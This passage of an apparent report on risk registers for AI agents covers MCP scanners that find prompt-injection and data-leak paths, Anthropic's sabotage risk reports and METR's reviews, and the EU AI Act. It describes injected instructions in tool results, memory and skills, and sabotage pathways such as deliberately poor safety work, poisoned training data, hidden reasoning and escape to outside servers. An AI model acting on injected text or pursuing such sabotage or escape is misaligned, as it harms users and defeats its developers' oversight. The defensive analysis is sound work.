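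*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also starts by searching the source code for unsafe commands, web requests and file access. It then tests whether an agent can reach the faulty code in practice, by running the server in a test environment and repeatedly rewriting a request to an agent until the agent triggers the flaw or the attempts run out.

| | MCP-BiFlow | VIPER-MCP |
|---|---|---|
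| Repositories scanned | 15,452 | 39,884 |
| Confirmed in the scan | 118 unsafe paths in 87 servers | 106 previously unknown flaws |
| Missed in a test on known flaws | 2 of 32 (6.2%) | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| False alarms | No rate given; reviewers confirmed 118 of 549 candidates | 0 of 130 servers without known flaws |

Both systems did much better than the existing tools in their tests. MCP-BiFlow found 30 of the 32 known flaws, while the next best program found 11. The two programs that Sun and colleagues compared with VIPER-MCP missed 64% and 73% of the vulnerable servers and raised false alarms on 43% and 25% of the others.

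VIPER-MCP's reported miss rate is probably too low. Of the 130 vulnerable servers in the test, 67 were included because VIPER-MCP had discovered their flaws. If it found all of those flaws again, its ten misses were among the other 63 servers, a miss rate of 16%. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of flaw that the system does not yet cover, such as those that allow attacks on database queries. The absence of false alarms is more convincing, although 130 servers are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one or two per cent.

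Reviewers rejected 431 of MCP-BiFlow's 549 candidates, but Hou and colleagues do not treat this as a false-alarm rate, because they applied strict standards before reporting anything to developers. Their first review had judged 278 candidates worth reporting. A team using the system should still expect to spend time on warnings that it ends up rejecting.

The GitHub hazard would have remained even if either system had reported no problems. MCP-BiFlow might detect that a tool returns text written by strangers, but it analyses one server at a time, so it can't show which tools on other servers that text may influence. VIPER-MCP is designed to ignore tools that are meant to do something powerful. It would not report a tool whose purpose is to run commands, yet Zhao and colleagues identify such a tool as one that could take in instructions, read private files and send them out.

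Both systems also need the source code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16%) offered only a remote service, with no public code. They built a system that predicts prompt injection hazards from tool descriptions alone, and it flagged 94 of the 95 vulnerable tools in a sample of 177. Flagging all 177 would have caught all 95, so this result is useful only if the system also raised few false alarms.

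Tool descriptions reveal some hazards but not others. Any tool that reads public web pages will return text written by strangers, and its description usually makes this clear. But the description of the text-editing tool would not have revealed how its code built a command. A thorough review therefore has to include the code as well as the descriptions, since reading descriptions can identify harmful combinations of tools but can miss flaws in how a tool was written.

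### From emulated tools to real ones

Testing a dangerous path can cause harm if the tools are real. ToolEmu, a system from 2023, avoided this by using a language model to simulate each tool. If an agent called a banking tool, for example, the model generated a plausible reply, and another model judged whether the agent had acted safely. Testers could try many situations without building the software or risking anyone's money. But a simulated reply may differ from what the real tool would return, so a test could show a failure that would never happen with the real tool or miss one that would.

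Later systems run more of the real software. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) executes untrusted tools in an isolated environment and reports when outside inputs, such as a local file or secret, appear where they should not. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) starts with a tool that can perform a high-risk operation, identifies which other tools could supply its input, and then tries to make an agent follow that chain. VIPER-MCP runs a real server with a real agent, which gives stronger evidence than emulation. However, it can test only servers that testers can start, whereas an emulator needs only a description.

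These systems look mainly for attacks. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, look for leaks that happen without an attacker, as in the calendar example. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the transaction record and sends the card number and security code as well. Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

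*D*ₒₑ = (*D*ₜᵣₐₙₛ \ (*D*ₙₑ꜀ ∪ *D*ᵢₙₜ)) ∩ *D*ₜₒₜₐₗ

where *D*ₜᵣₐₙₛ is what the agent sent, *D*ₙₑ꜀ is what the task required, *D*ᵢₙₜ is what the user meant to share and *D*ₜₒₜₐₗ is everything the agent had read. In words, it is whatever the agent read and sent that was neither necessary nor intended.

AgentRaft builds a graph of tools, writes a request for each path from a source to an exit, and tracks the data as the agent carries out the task. Several language models then vote on whether the agent shared too much. In a test environment based on 6,675 real tools, 57% of the possible paths exposed too much data. The researchers triggered these paths deliberately, so the result doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary tasks leak data. It shows that a search should include paths with no outside content. In the example with 20 tools, the five that read private data and the four that send data out form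 20 such paths, in addition to the 120 for attacks.

### Adding newly reported attacks

A search at launch can look only for the kinds of path that the team already knows. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a system of the same name that helps teams keep up with new reports. The system collects articles, research papers and vulnerability notices, and a language model classifies those that seem relevant using *MCP-38* (2026), a list of 38 threats that includes chaining harmless tools. It also records which attacks lead to others, so a user can ask which tools an attacker could reach from a given starting point through documented attacks.

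This could prompt a team to reconsider an old exclusion when someone reports a new kind of path. But the system doesn't examine the team's own agent, and it can't include a path that nobody has reported. Shen and colleagues evaluated it on a single incident, the GitHub leak, and gave no error rates. They gave the system a news article, and it correctly classified the incident as prompt injection followed by data theft.

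The same test shows a risk of relying on secondary reports. Shen and colleagues describe a planted file and stolen access tokens, whereas the original report describes a planted issue and stolen personal information. A team that based its register only on the later account might restrict access to tokens but leave salary data exposed. Shen and colleagues also state that existing tools cannot detect attacks built from several harmless tools, although Invariant Labs had released a preview of toxic flow analysis nine months earlier.

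### Paths that a search can miss

One wrong label can leave many paths off the team's list. Suppose one of the six tools that take in outside content fetches web pages, and the team overlooks that it can also send data out in the web addresses it requests. With the correct label, the team would count five sending tools and 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 paths. It counts only four, so its list has 120. The missing 30 include the path the wholesaler overlooked, which starts and ends with the same web tool.

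Attackers can also write descriptions to hide an ability. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. One skill for editing presentations included an instruction to run a backup script after every edit, and the script sent the file to an outside server. The instruction looked harmless on its own, and the code could have been legitimate in another skill, so the researchers' scanner combines both in one graph. In a test on 234 skills, it found 95% of the malicious ones, and about one in five of its warnings was false.

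Adding one sending tool to the original 20 tools would raise the number of candidate paths from 120 to 150, even if the new tool were safe on its own. A program that reads code may miss a newly added tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that its scanner could not yet identify tools that a server adds from a list while running. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) notes that plugins and remote MCP tools can also hide connections. A team should therefore take its list of tools from the running agent and repeat the search whenever that list changes. This still won't catch a server that changes what a tool does but keeps its name and description.

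Memory can carry an attack from one session to another. If the wholesaler's agent keeps notes between tasks, it could save part of a fraudster's email on Monday, then open the note on Thursday while working on a contract and follow the instructions in it. A search that considers each session separately would find no outside content on Thursday. The rule of one repository per session has a similar gap, because an agent could save private data in one session and publish it in the next. To include these paths in the search, the team should treat the memory as a tool that can return both outside content and private data.

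A path can also run through several agents. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes attacks in which a series of harmless-looking interactions between agents results in a data leak. For example, one agent might summarise web pages in a shared document, and another might read that document, look up contracts and send emails. Someone reviewing only the second agent could treat the shared document as trusted internal content. Searching all the agents together solves this problem, but three connected agents, each with the same mix of 20 tools, would have 18 × 15 × 12 = 3,240 candidate paths, 27 times as many as one agent.

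Some harms do not involve a leak. An agent might repeat an expensive action without stopping, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that existing analysis tools do not specifically check for this. A search for the three labels would also miss the wholesaler's payment fraud, because the agent doesn't need to read private data or send any out. A fourth label, for tools that change something important, would reveal this path. If three of the 20 tools had that label, the team would need to check another 6 × 3 = 18 paths from outside content to a harmful change. The team would still need a different method for the misread invoice, where the agent makes the same kind of change because of its own mistake.

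## Anthropic's risk reports and whether their lists of paths are complete

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic supplements its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk reports, which estimate how much risk its current models pose. It published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 as practice for a duty that would apply to more capable models. The report quotes that duty, which would require Anthropic to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks" from models with misaligned goals (goals that conflict with what their developers intend) but would not require a complete list.

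### The argument of the pilot report

Anthropic (2025) assessed what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4 and named nine pathways:

1. Frequent, deliberately poor work on safety research
2. A few targeted acts of sabotage against safety research
3. Hidden weaknesses in code that later models could exploit
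4. Corrupted training data for later models
5. Leaks of confidential information that damage the developer
6. Escape to an outside server, where the model keeps itself running
7. An unauthorised instance that keeps running inside the company
8. Sabotage of research at other AI developers
9. Distorted information for decision-makers in major governments

For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. It then rated the factors that make success unlikely as weak, moderate or strong. The first pathway, for example, needs only simple actions but a great many of them, and Anthropic's main reassurance is that Opus 4 seems to have no lasting goal that would motivate so many. Anthropic argued that each pathway contributes little risk and concluded that the total was "very low, but not completely negligible".

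This conclusion needs a further premise, which is that the nine pathways cover nearly all of the risk. If *p*₁ to *p*₉ are the chances of a catastrophe through each pathway, then

*P*(catastrophe) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₉ + *p*ₒₜₕₑᵣ

The last term is the chance of a catastrophe through a pathway that nobody listed, like the extra category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of reactor accidents. As an invented example, suppose each of the nine listed pathways had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so that together they added at most 9 in 10,000. If the unlisted pathways together had a 1 in 100 chance, they would make up most of the total, and studying the nine more closely would not reveal this. Anthropic gave no numbers because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on a precise estimate.

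### How Anthropic chose the nine

The nine pathways are intermediate outcomes that could lead to a catastrophe, not catastrophes themselves. Corrupted training data, for instance, harms nobody until a later model acts on it. Anthropic chose intermediate outcomes because it expects the "overwhelming majority" of the risk to pass through one of the nine, or through something similar that the same safeguards address. The list is easier to defend than a list of catastrophes would be, because one successful escape could lead to many different disasters.

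Seven of the nine pathways concern the use of models inside Anthropic. The company expects its models to get their most powerful access there first, along with plenty of computing power and the best opportunity to influence later AI systems. These are sensible reasons to focus on internal use, but the discussion of the pathways doesn't list any candidates that the team considered and rejected. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting and review led them to "substantially revise" their threat models, but they don't list the revisions. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the team rejected a missing pathway or overlooked it.

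Anthropic's scope excluded harm in which people's deliberate misuse plays a central role, as well as milder misalignment such as flattering users or writing code merely to pass a test. Anthropic also gave little attention to what its customers' agents might do. Customers can connect Claude to whatever tools they like, and may not tell Anthropic what those tools can affect. The wholesaler's mail agent is one of these customer agents, so the wholesaler can't use Anthropic's conclusion as evidence about its own register.

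Under the heading "Other Pathways", Anthropic claimed that its evidence also largely mitigates any severe sabotage pathway missing from its list, but declined to argue that its "limited taxonomy of risks is sufficient". The evidence consists mainly of three general findings: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

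This is a reasonable way to limit the last term in the formula. A model that lacks the skill to carry out nine difficult plans probably lacks the skill for a tenth. As Anthropic acknowledged, the reasoning is weaker for harm that takes one simple action. Leaking confidential information is the clearest example on the list, and it was the pathway Anthropic felt least able to rule out. The general findings would have given little assurance against an unlisted pathway of the same kind.

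Anthropic also set out conditions under which the assessment's argument would cover a later model, and judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, did not meet them.

### What METR's agreement can show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot at Anthropic's request. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the premise about coverage, which is that sabotage risk is low overall if all nine pathways contribute little. METR rated both the reasoning and the information behind this premise "Sufficient" and marked its own position as "Agree".

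"Sufficient" means that METR found no problems, or only minor ones unlikely to affect the main conclusion. METR could give this rating without searching for other pathways. The review does not include METR's own list of pathways, so readers have nothing to compare with Anthropic's list to estimate what both missed. METR also gives no reasons for this rating.

METR had unusual access. It read the unredacted report, received written and spoken answers, and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed, but had interviewed only one employee by the time of writing. METR asked about the model's training and reasoning, the accuracy of monitoring, and whether any employee had raised concerns. It did not ask, in the checklist or in its five follow-up requests, which pathways Anthropic had considered and dropped.

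Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details in one of those requests, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer with the same access could ask for discarded pathways and might get similarly useful corrections.

METR's agreement is still some evidence that the list had no glaring gap, because its staff study these threats and noticed a smaller gap. They pointed out that the first two pathways mostly covered how well a model carries out research tasks and neglected how it might steer a team towards the wrong questions, which could waste a year of safety research even if the model did every experiment competently.

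The premise could be true even if the list were incomplete. METR agreed that the overall risk was low partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, which would also limit the risk from unlisted pathways. Its 2025 agreement therefore doesn't automatically apply to a more capable model with the same list.

### Nine pathways become eight, then six

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 listed eight pathways. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with a limited release, listed six. Neither document included a new pathway.

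| Pathway | Opus 4, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Reason given with the pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks that damage the developer | Listed | Removed | Not listed | None |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Listed | Listed | Left out | No general release |
| Distorted information for governments | Listed | Listed | Left out | No general release |
| Number of pathways | 9 | 8 | 6 | |

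The leak pathway is the most surprising removal, because in the pilot Anthropic had called it the least well mitigated of the nine and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. Anthropic may have dropped it because, according to the pilot, a leak would contribute far less to a catastrophe than the other pathways, and it counts as a catastrophic risk only if one assumes that Anthropic's success makes the world safer. That would be a defensible reason, but Anthropic doesn't give it in the February discussion.

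When a pathway stays on the list, readers can see whether the argument against it weakens. They can do this for deliberately poor work by Anthropic's model, but not for leaks. In October 2025, Anthropic thought such work was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a safety experiment. The following February, it changed "triple" to "quadruple" and described its limited dependence on AI as a weak reassurance rather than a moderate one.

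Anthropic also changed its claim about unlisted pathways. In February it argued that the eight listed pathways, together with others that have similar causes and safeguards, cover the "vast majority of relevant risk". The pilot had stated a similar expectation when it introduced its nine, but did not rely on it when discussing unlisted pathways. Anthropic repeated its earlier warning that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks. Including similar pathways makes the claim hard to test, because if someone finds a ninth pathway, Anthropic can reply that it resembles one of the eight.

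The two removals in April are better documented. Anthropic explained that the update did not consider risk from outside use because Mythos Preview was not generally available, which greatly reduced that risk. But the two removed pathways depend more on who uses a model than on how many people do, and a limited release could still include a government or another AI developer. A stronger reason would have been that no customer of either kind used the model for important decisions or research. The exclusion would also need a new review before any general release.

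Someone who compared only the titles of the pathways would notice a deleted pathway but not a change in scope. In February, Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" in the threat. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes", although it still counted clearly undesirable actions that raise risk as an unintended side effect. The description of the threat gives no reason for the change.

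The April update also lists possible sources of misalignment, divided into those that would show up in the data from the last stage of training and those that would not. The two groups cover every source by definition, but the five examples within them may not, and Anthropic introduces them only as "some possible sources". Readers can miss this difference when an outline looks finished, as they can with an STPA table.

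### METR's March review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a revised version of the Opus 4.6 report from 3 March. METR again agreed that low risk across the listed pathways indicates low risk overall, and again rated the reasoning and information "Sufficient". The review lists the eight pathways but does not mention that a ninth had been removed.

The Opus 4.6 report lists conditions that would call its argument into doubt, such as credible evidence that a major government relies heavily on an AI model for important decisions. According to METR, the pilot included a similar condition about another major AI developer using Claude at scale, which the Opus 4.6 report omits. METR wanted it restored because the case against sabotage at other developers would be much weaker without it. Reviewers can find omissions like this by comparing two editions of a register.

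Anthropic had limited the report's overall assessment to use inside the company. In an earlier draft of its review, METR objected that misaligned behaviour might spread among models outside and then reach those inside, a possibility that "seems assumed away without being reasoned about". METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. It had classed the issue as minor, but the same kind of gap occurs whenever a boundary separates two systems that exchange text.

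METR's agreement was less firm than in 2025. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise a test. For three pathways where the conclusions rely on those tests, METR only "mostly" agreed. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of ordinary use are weak evidence about sabotage that would take effect only through a later model.

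METR recommended a broad analysis of how Anthropic uses AI systems and what opportunities for sabotage those systems might have, which could have improved the list itself. Anthropic could check the pathways against the resulting model of its organisation, much as analysts use a control structure in STPA. The model would also give the two organisations a clearer reference point for their agreement about eight pathways.

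METR's independence also had limits. Under the pilot's terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic asked METR to make its description of one minor issue less revealing. METR said that the lost information did not affect its main conclusions and that it wanted to end the general veto in future.

### Research that speeds up before it is fully automated

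Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the broader document from February, covered four threats: sabotage, automated research and development, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and new kinds of such weapons. Anthropic argued that it could develop stronger safeguards by concentrating on a few threats than by analysing many briefly.

The report explains how Anthropic chose these threats. A threat should combine severe potential damage with high likelihood, and AI should have a clear role in creating it. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless AI is likely to change the pattern. It also considers how much work on one threat would help with others, and whether there would be early warning signs.

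An appendix names risks that other parts of the company handle, including child safety, political bias, job losses and the use of AI in cyberattacks. This helps readers see that Anthropic considered these subjects and where it assigned them. But Anthropic doesn't list the candidates that failed the criteria, so readers can't check how it applied those criteria.

METR found a gap within one of the four chosen threats. Anthropic described the danger of automated research as rapid acceleration in technical fields, which could upset the balance of power between countries or add to the harm from misaligned AI. It rated the risk "very low" because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to "fully automate" the necessary work. In May, METR objected that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

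Anthropic's test for excluding the risk therefore covered only part of it. If a model could do two-thirds of a team's work almost instantly but people were still needed for the rest, the team could work up to three times as fast, and the test would still show that full automation was far away. The wholesaler made the same kind of mistake when it looked for an upload tool and concluded that no data could leave.

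METR also criticised a survey of Anthropic's employees because the sample was small, the questions offered too little detail, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its March review, METR had already questioned a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

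On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The second reason has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument, since a lack of full automation doesn't rule out large acceleration.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of Anthropic's planned changes. METR dropped its complaints about how Anthropic presented the evidence but kept its objection about acceleration. Both versions apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using.

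### The August report

Anthropic's next full risk report, from August 2026, has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) still counts four, probably because it treats known and new weapons separately. Anthropic therefore seems to have merged two headings rather than removed a threat.

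Merging risks into one entry can still hide information. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. The two risks also had different safeguards. A register that combines such risks should keep a separate rating for each so that readers can tell which one has changed.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is. It had also become less sure of its measurements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The comment was about Model 2, which was more capable than Anthropic's released models and which it had no plans to release.

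Doubts about measuring capability also make it harder to rule out risks from missing pathways. In the pilot, Anthropic relied on general findings about capability, concealment and goals to cover any pathways it hadn't listed. By March, METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals. Limited capability provides less reassurance as models become more capable, and by August Anthropic's own tests had become worse at measuring how much more capable its models were. Anthropic therefore had more reason to list additional pathways than when it listed the original nine.

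### Assumptions about safeguards and test environments

The assessors in GovTech's Researcher example rated some risks as unlikely because safeguards were in place. Anthropic's assumption about a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons proved wrong. rud.is reports that the August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively judged the risk from known weapons to be worse. The threat was already on its list, so Anthropic had an entry to correct. If it had left the threat off because the classifier was in place, finding the gap might not have prompted anyone to revisit that decision.

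Commentary on the August report describes other failures. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that Anthropic cited recent cyber incidents inside the company. Neither account replaces an incident record that shows what staff had assumed, what was true and what they changed.

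Tests of hacking skills depend heavily on one such assumption, that the test environment is isolated. Suppose a developer asks an agent to break into a practice network that staff believe has no connection to the internet. In the risk register, the developer marks harm to outside systems as "not applicable" because the environment is isolated. If someone has left a connection open, the agent might reach a real company's server and attack it as though it were part of the exercise.

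This invented case would not fit any of the six pathways from April. The agent isn't undermining safety research, preparing the way for a later model or trying to escape. It might not count as misaligned, because it believes it has permission, and Anthropic had by then excluded honest mistakes. The February wording could have covered it only if the attack raised the risk of a later catastrophe. A developer could therefore harm an uninvolved company during a test without contradicting its list of catastrophic pathways.

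Anthropic had reasons to check isolation repeatedly. In April it reported that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and that the model's cybersecurity skill made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but warned that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

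The entry on outside systems should therefore name the person responsible for the test environment and the date someone last confirmed that it was isolated. If it turns out not to be isolated, the developer also needs to find every other entry that assumed it was. An open connection could invalidate both the exclusion of harm to outsiders and the low rating for a model's escape.

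## The EU AI Act on which risks must be listed and which may be left out

The EU AI Act gives companies less choice about which risks to cover than Anthropic had when it chose the threats for its risk reports. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must identify risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, which could spread widely enough to affect the EU as a whole.

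The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9, on risk management, or Annex IV, on technical documentation, but it postponed the date from which providers must comply with them.

### Which agents the high-risk rules cover

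Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they include recruitment, credit scoring and education, and the rules for them apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers fixed these dates rather than tying them to the publication of technical standards.

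As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 9 yet, and some may never have to. Under the Omnibus, the rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company could start selling a recruitment agent in November 2027 and continue for years without an Article 9 assessment. If public authorities use the agent, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is hard to apply to agents because their tools change often and the Omnibus does not specify whether a new tool counts as a significant design change.

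The wholesaler's mail agent is outside Annex III, so Article 9 does not apply to it. Even if Article 9 applied, payment fraud might not belong in the assessment, because the main loss would be the company's own money. A register built only to satisfy the Act would omit many hazards a business cares about.

Suppose a software company sells employers a recruitment agent that reads applications in a shared mailbox, ranks the candidates and emails them to arrange interviews. It can also fetch web pages to view candidates' portfolios. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so this agent is high-risk. The software company is its provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

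### The risks a provider must identify

Article 9 requires a documented risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. Its second paragraph sets out four steps, shown here with invented examples.

| Step | What the provider must do | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9(2)(a) | Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of intended use | The agent ranks older applicants lower |
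| 9(2)(b) | Estimate and evaluate risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | A busy recruiter lets the agent reject people without checking its ranking |
| 9(2)(c) | Evaluate other risks that may arise, using data from monitoring after release | Employers report that the agent confuses applicants with the same name |
| 9(2)(d) | Adopt measures against the risks identified in step (a) | The provider tests rankings across age groups and corrects the bias |

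The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse but not reasonably foreseeable risk. The definition covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems", as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider therefore has to consider misuse that results from interaction with other systems as well as from human behaviour.

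The duty to identify risks in step (a) probably covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, although its literal wording covers only intended use. Misuse first appears in step (b), when the provider estimates risks, but nobody can estimate a risk without identifying it first. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also includes both kinds of risk among those providers should identify.

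Unlike GovTech's framework, Article 9 sets no minimum score for likelihood or impact. The word "reasonably" suggests a comparison with what a competent provider would have found, so a company could not defend an omission by showing that its own search was poor. The duty is therefore a form of relative completeness, judged against a standard that is less precise than a numbered list but harder to satisfy by filling in a template.

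Step (c) requires providers to keep looking for risks after launch. Under Article 72, they must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, from deployers or other sources, and, where relevant, analyse interactions with other AI systems. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to recruitment systems.

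Article 9(3) then narrows the list to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. For example, the provider may be unable to stop a manager from refusing to hire women despite reading a fair ranking. But a provider can nearly always warn customers about a dangerous combination of tools, so this limit is a weak reason for leaving such a combination out.

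The limit can also hide a provider's decision to exclude a risk. The provider has to think of the risk before it can decide that neither design nor information would reduce it, but if it then leaves the risk out without a note, the register looks as if the provider had never considered it.

### What the technical file must contain

Annex IV lists what providers must include in a system's technical documentation. Point 5 requires a detailed description of the Article 9 risk management system. Point 3 requires information on foreseeable unintended outcomes and on sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination. Point 1 requires a description of how the system interacts with outside software, where applicable. For an agent, this should include its tools.

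None of these points expressly requires a list of rejected risks or the reasons for rejecting them. The best argument for such a duty is recital 65, which calls for "justification and documentation" of significant decisions, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Removing a serious hazard from the register is surely a significant decision. But a recital helps people interpret the law and does not create a duty by itself, so a provider could argue that describing its process is enough. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, is more explicit about exclusions because it requires reasons for leaving out controls.

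A careful provider should record its reasons for leaving a risk out anyway. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and an authority investigating a leak in year six may want to know why leaks were not on the list of risks. A dated record would show what the provider knew at the time, so the provider would not have to rely on the memory of staff who may have left.

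The Omnibus allows small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, to provide the Annex IV information in less detail, on a simplified form that the Commission will design. If the form has a box for identified risks but none for rejected ones, many companies will probably record only the identified risks.

Most providers of recruitment systems will also assess their own compliance, because the Act does not require an outside body to approve these systems before sale. An authority may therefore not read the list of risks until something has gone wrong.

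### Recording why a system is not high-risk

The Act is stricter about documentation when a provider excludes a whole system. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. At least one of four conditions must apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
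- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their performance at work. The recruitment agent ranks candidates, so its provider can't use the exemption.

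Suppose the company also sells a basic version that only sorts applications into folders by job title. This looks like a narrow procedural task. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before release, give it to a national authority on request and register the system in an EU database. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, lawmakers restored the registration duty in spring 2026 during negotiations on the Omnibus.

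The Omnibus also removed two items from Annex VIII, which lists what providers must register. It deleted point 7, which required a short summary of the provider's grounds for relying on a condition, and point 9, which required a list of the countries where the system was available. The public can still see that a provider relied on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not why it thought the condition applied. Those reasons remain in a file that authorities can request.

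The exemption also depends mainly on how a system affects decisions, whereas the risk of a data leak depends on its tools. The basic version could read the same confidential applications and fetch the same web pages as the ranking version. If the provider exempts it, Article 9 no longer requires anyone to identify the risk of a leak. Lawyers could disagree about whether meeting one of the four conditions is enough for the exemption, or whether the provider must also show that the system poses no significant risk to fundamental rights. That would be difficult to show if the system could leak hundreds of applications. The stricter reading fits the opening words of Article 6(3) better, but the next sentence applies the exemption whenever one condition is met.

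The Commission was due to publish guidelines on this classification by 2 February 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the guidelines were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July. A provider that now documents its exemption should record which version it used.

### The draft European standard

European standards could make Article 9 more specific. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard numbered prEN 18228 from the two main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, supports the Act and is mainly for providers. If the EU cites the final standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

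That had not happened by late 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* shows that the draft entered its public enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months later than planned, with publication forecast for 30 March 2027. The Finnish national body collected comments from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), and the German one from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

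CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure for AI standards that lets the organisations skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and defer comments to the next version. Providers would get a standard sooner, but if a commenter pointed out a missing type of hazard, the gap could remain until the second edition.

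The draft devotes about five of its 71 pages to identifying risks. The steps cover the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, the system's characteristics, and then hazards and the situations in which people are exposed to them. An informative annex gives examples of hazards, but providers would not have to work through it. The draft also has a clause on the "completeness of risk control". In ISO 14971, the medical device standard from which the draft borrows some definitions, the clause with that title concerns whether the manufacturer has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified, not whether it identified them all.

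Several of the draft's definitions would help with agents. Under the draft, cyber threats can be hazards, misuse can be intentional, and a user is anyone who interacts with the deployed system. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV arguably meets this definition, even though the employer would call only its recruiters users. IBM's questionnaire had a narrower definition, which led the wholesaler's purchasing manager to exclude prompt injection.

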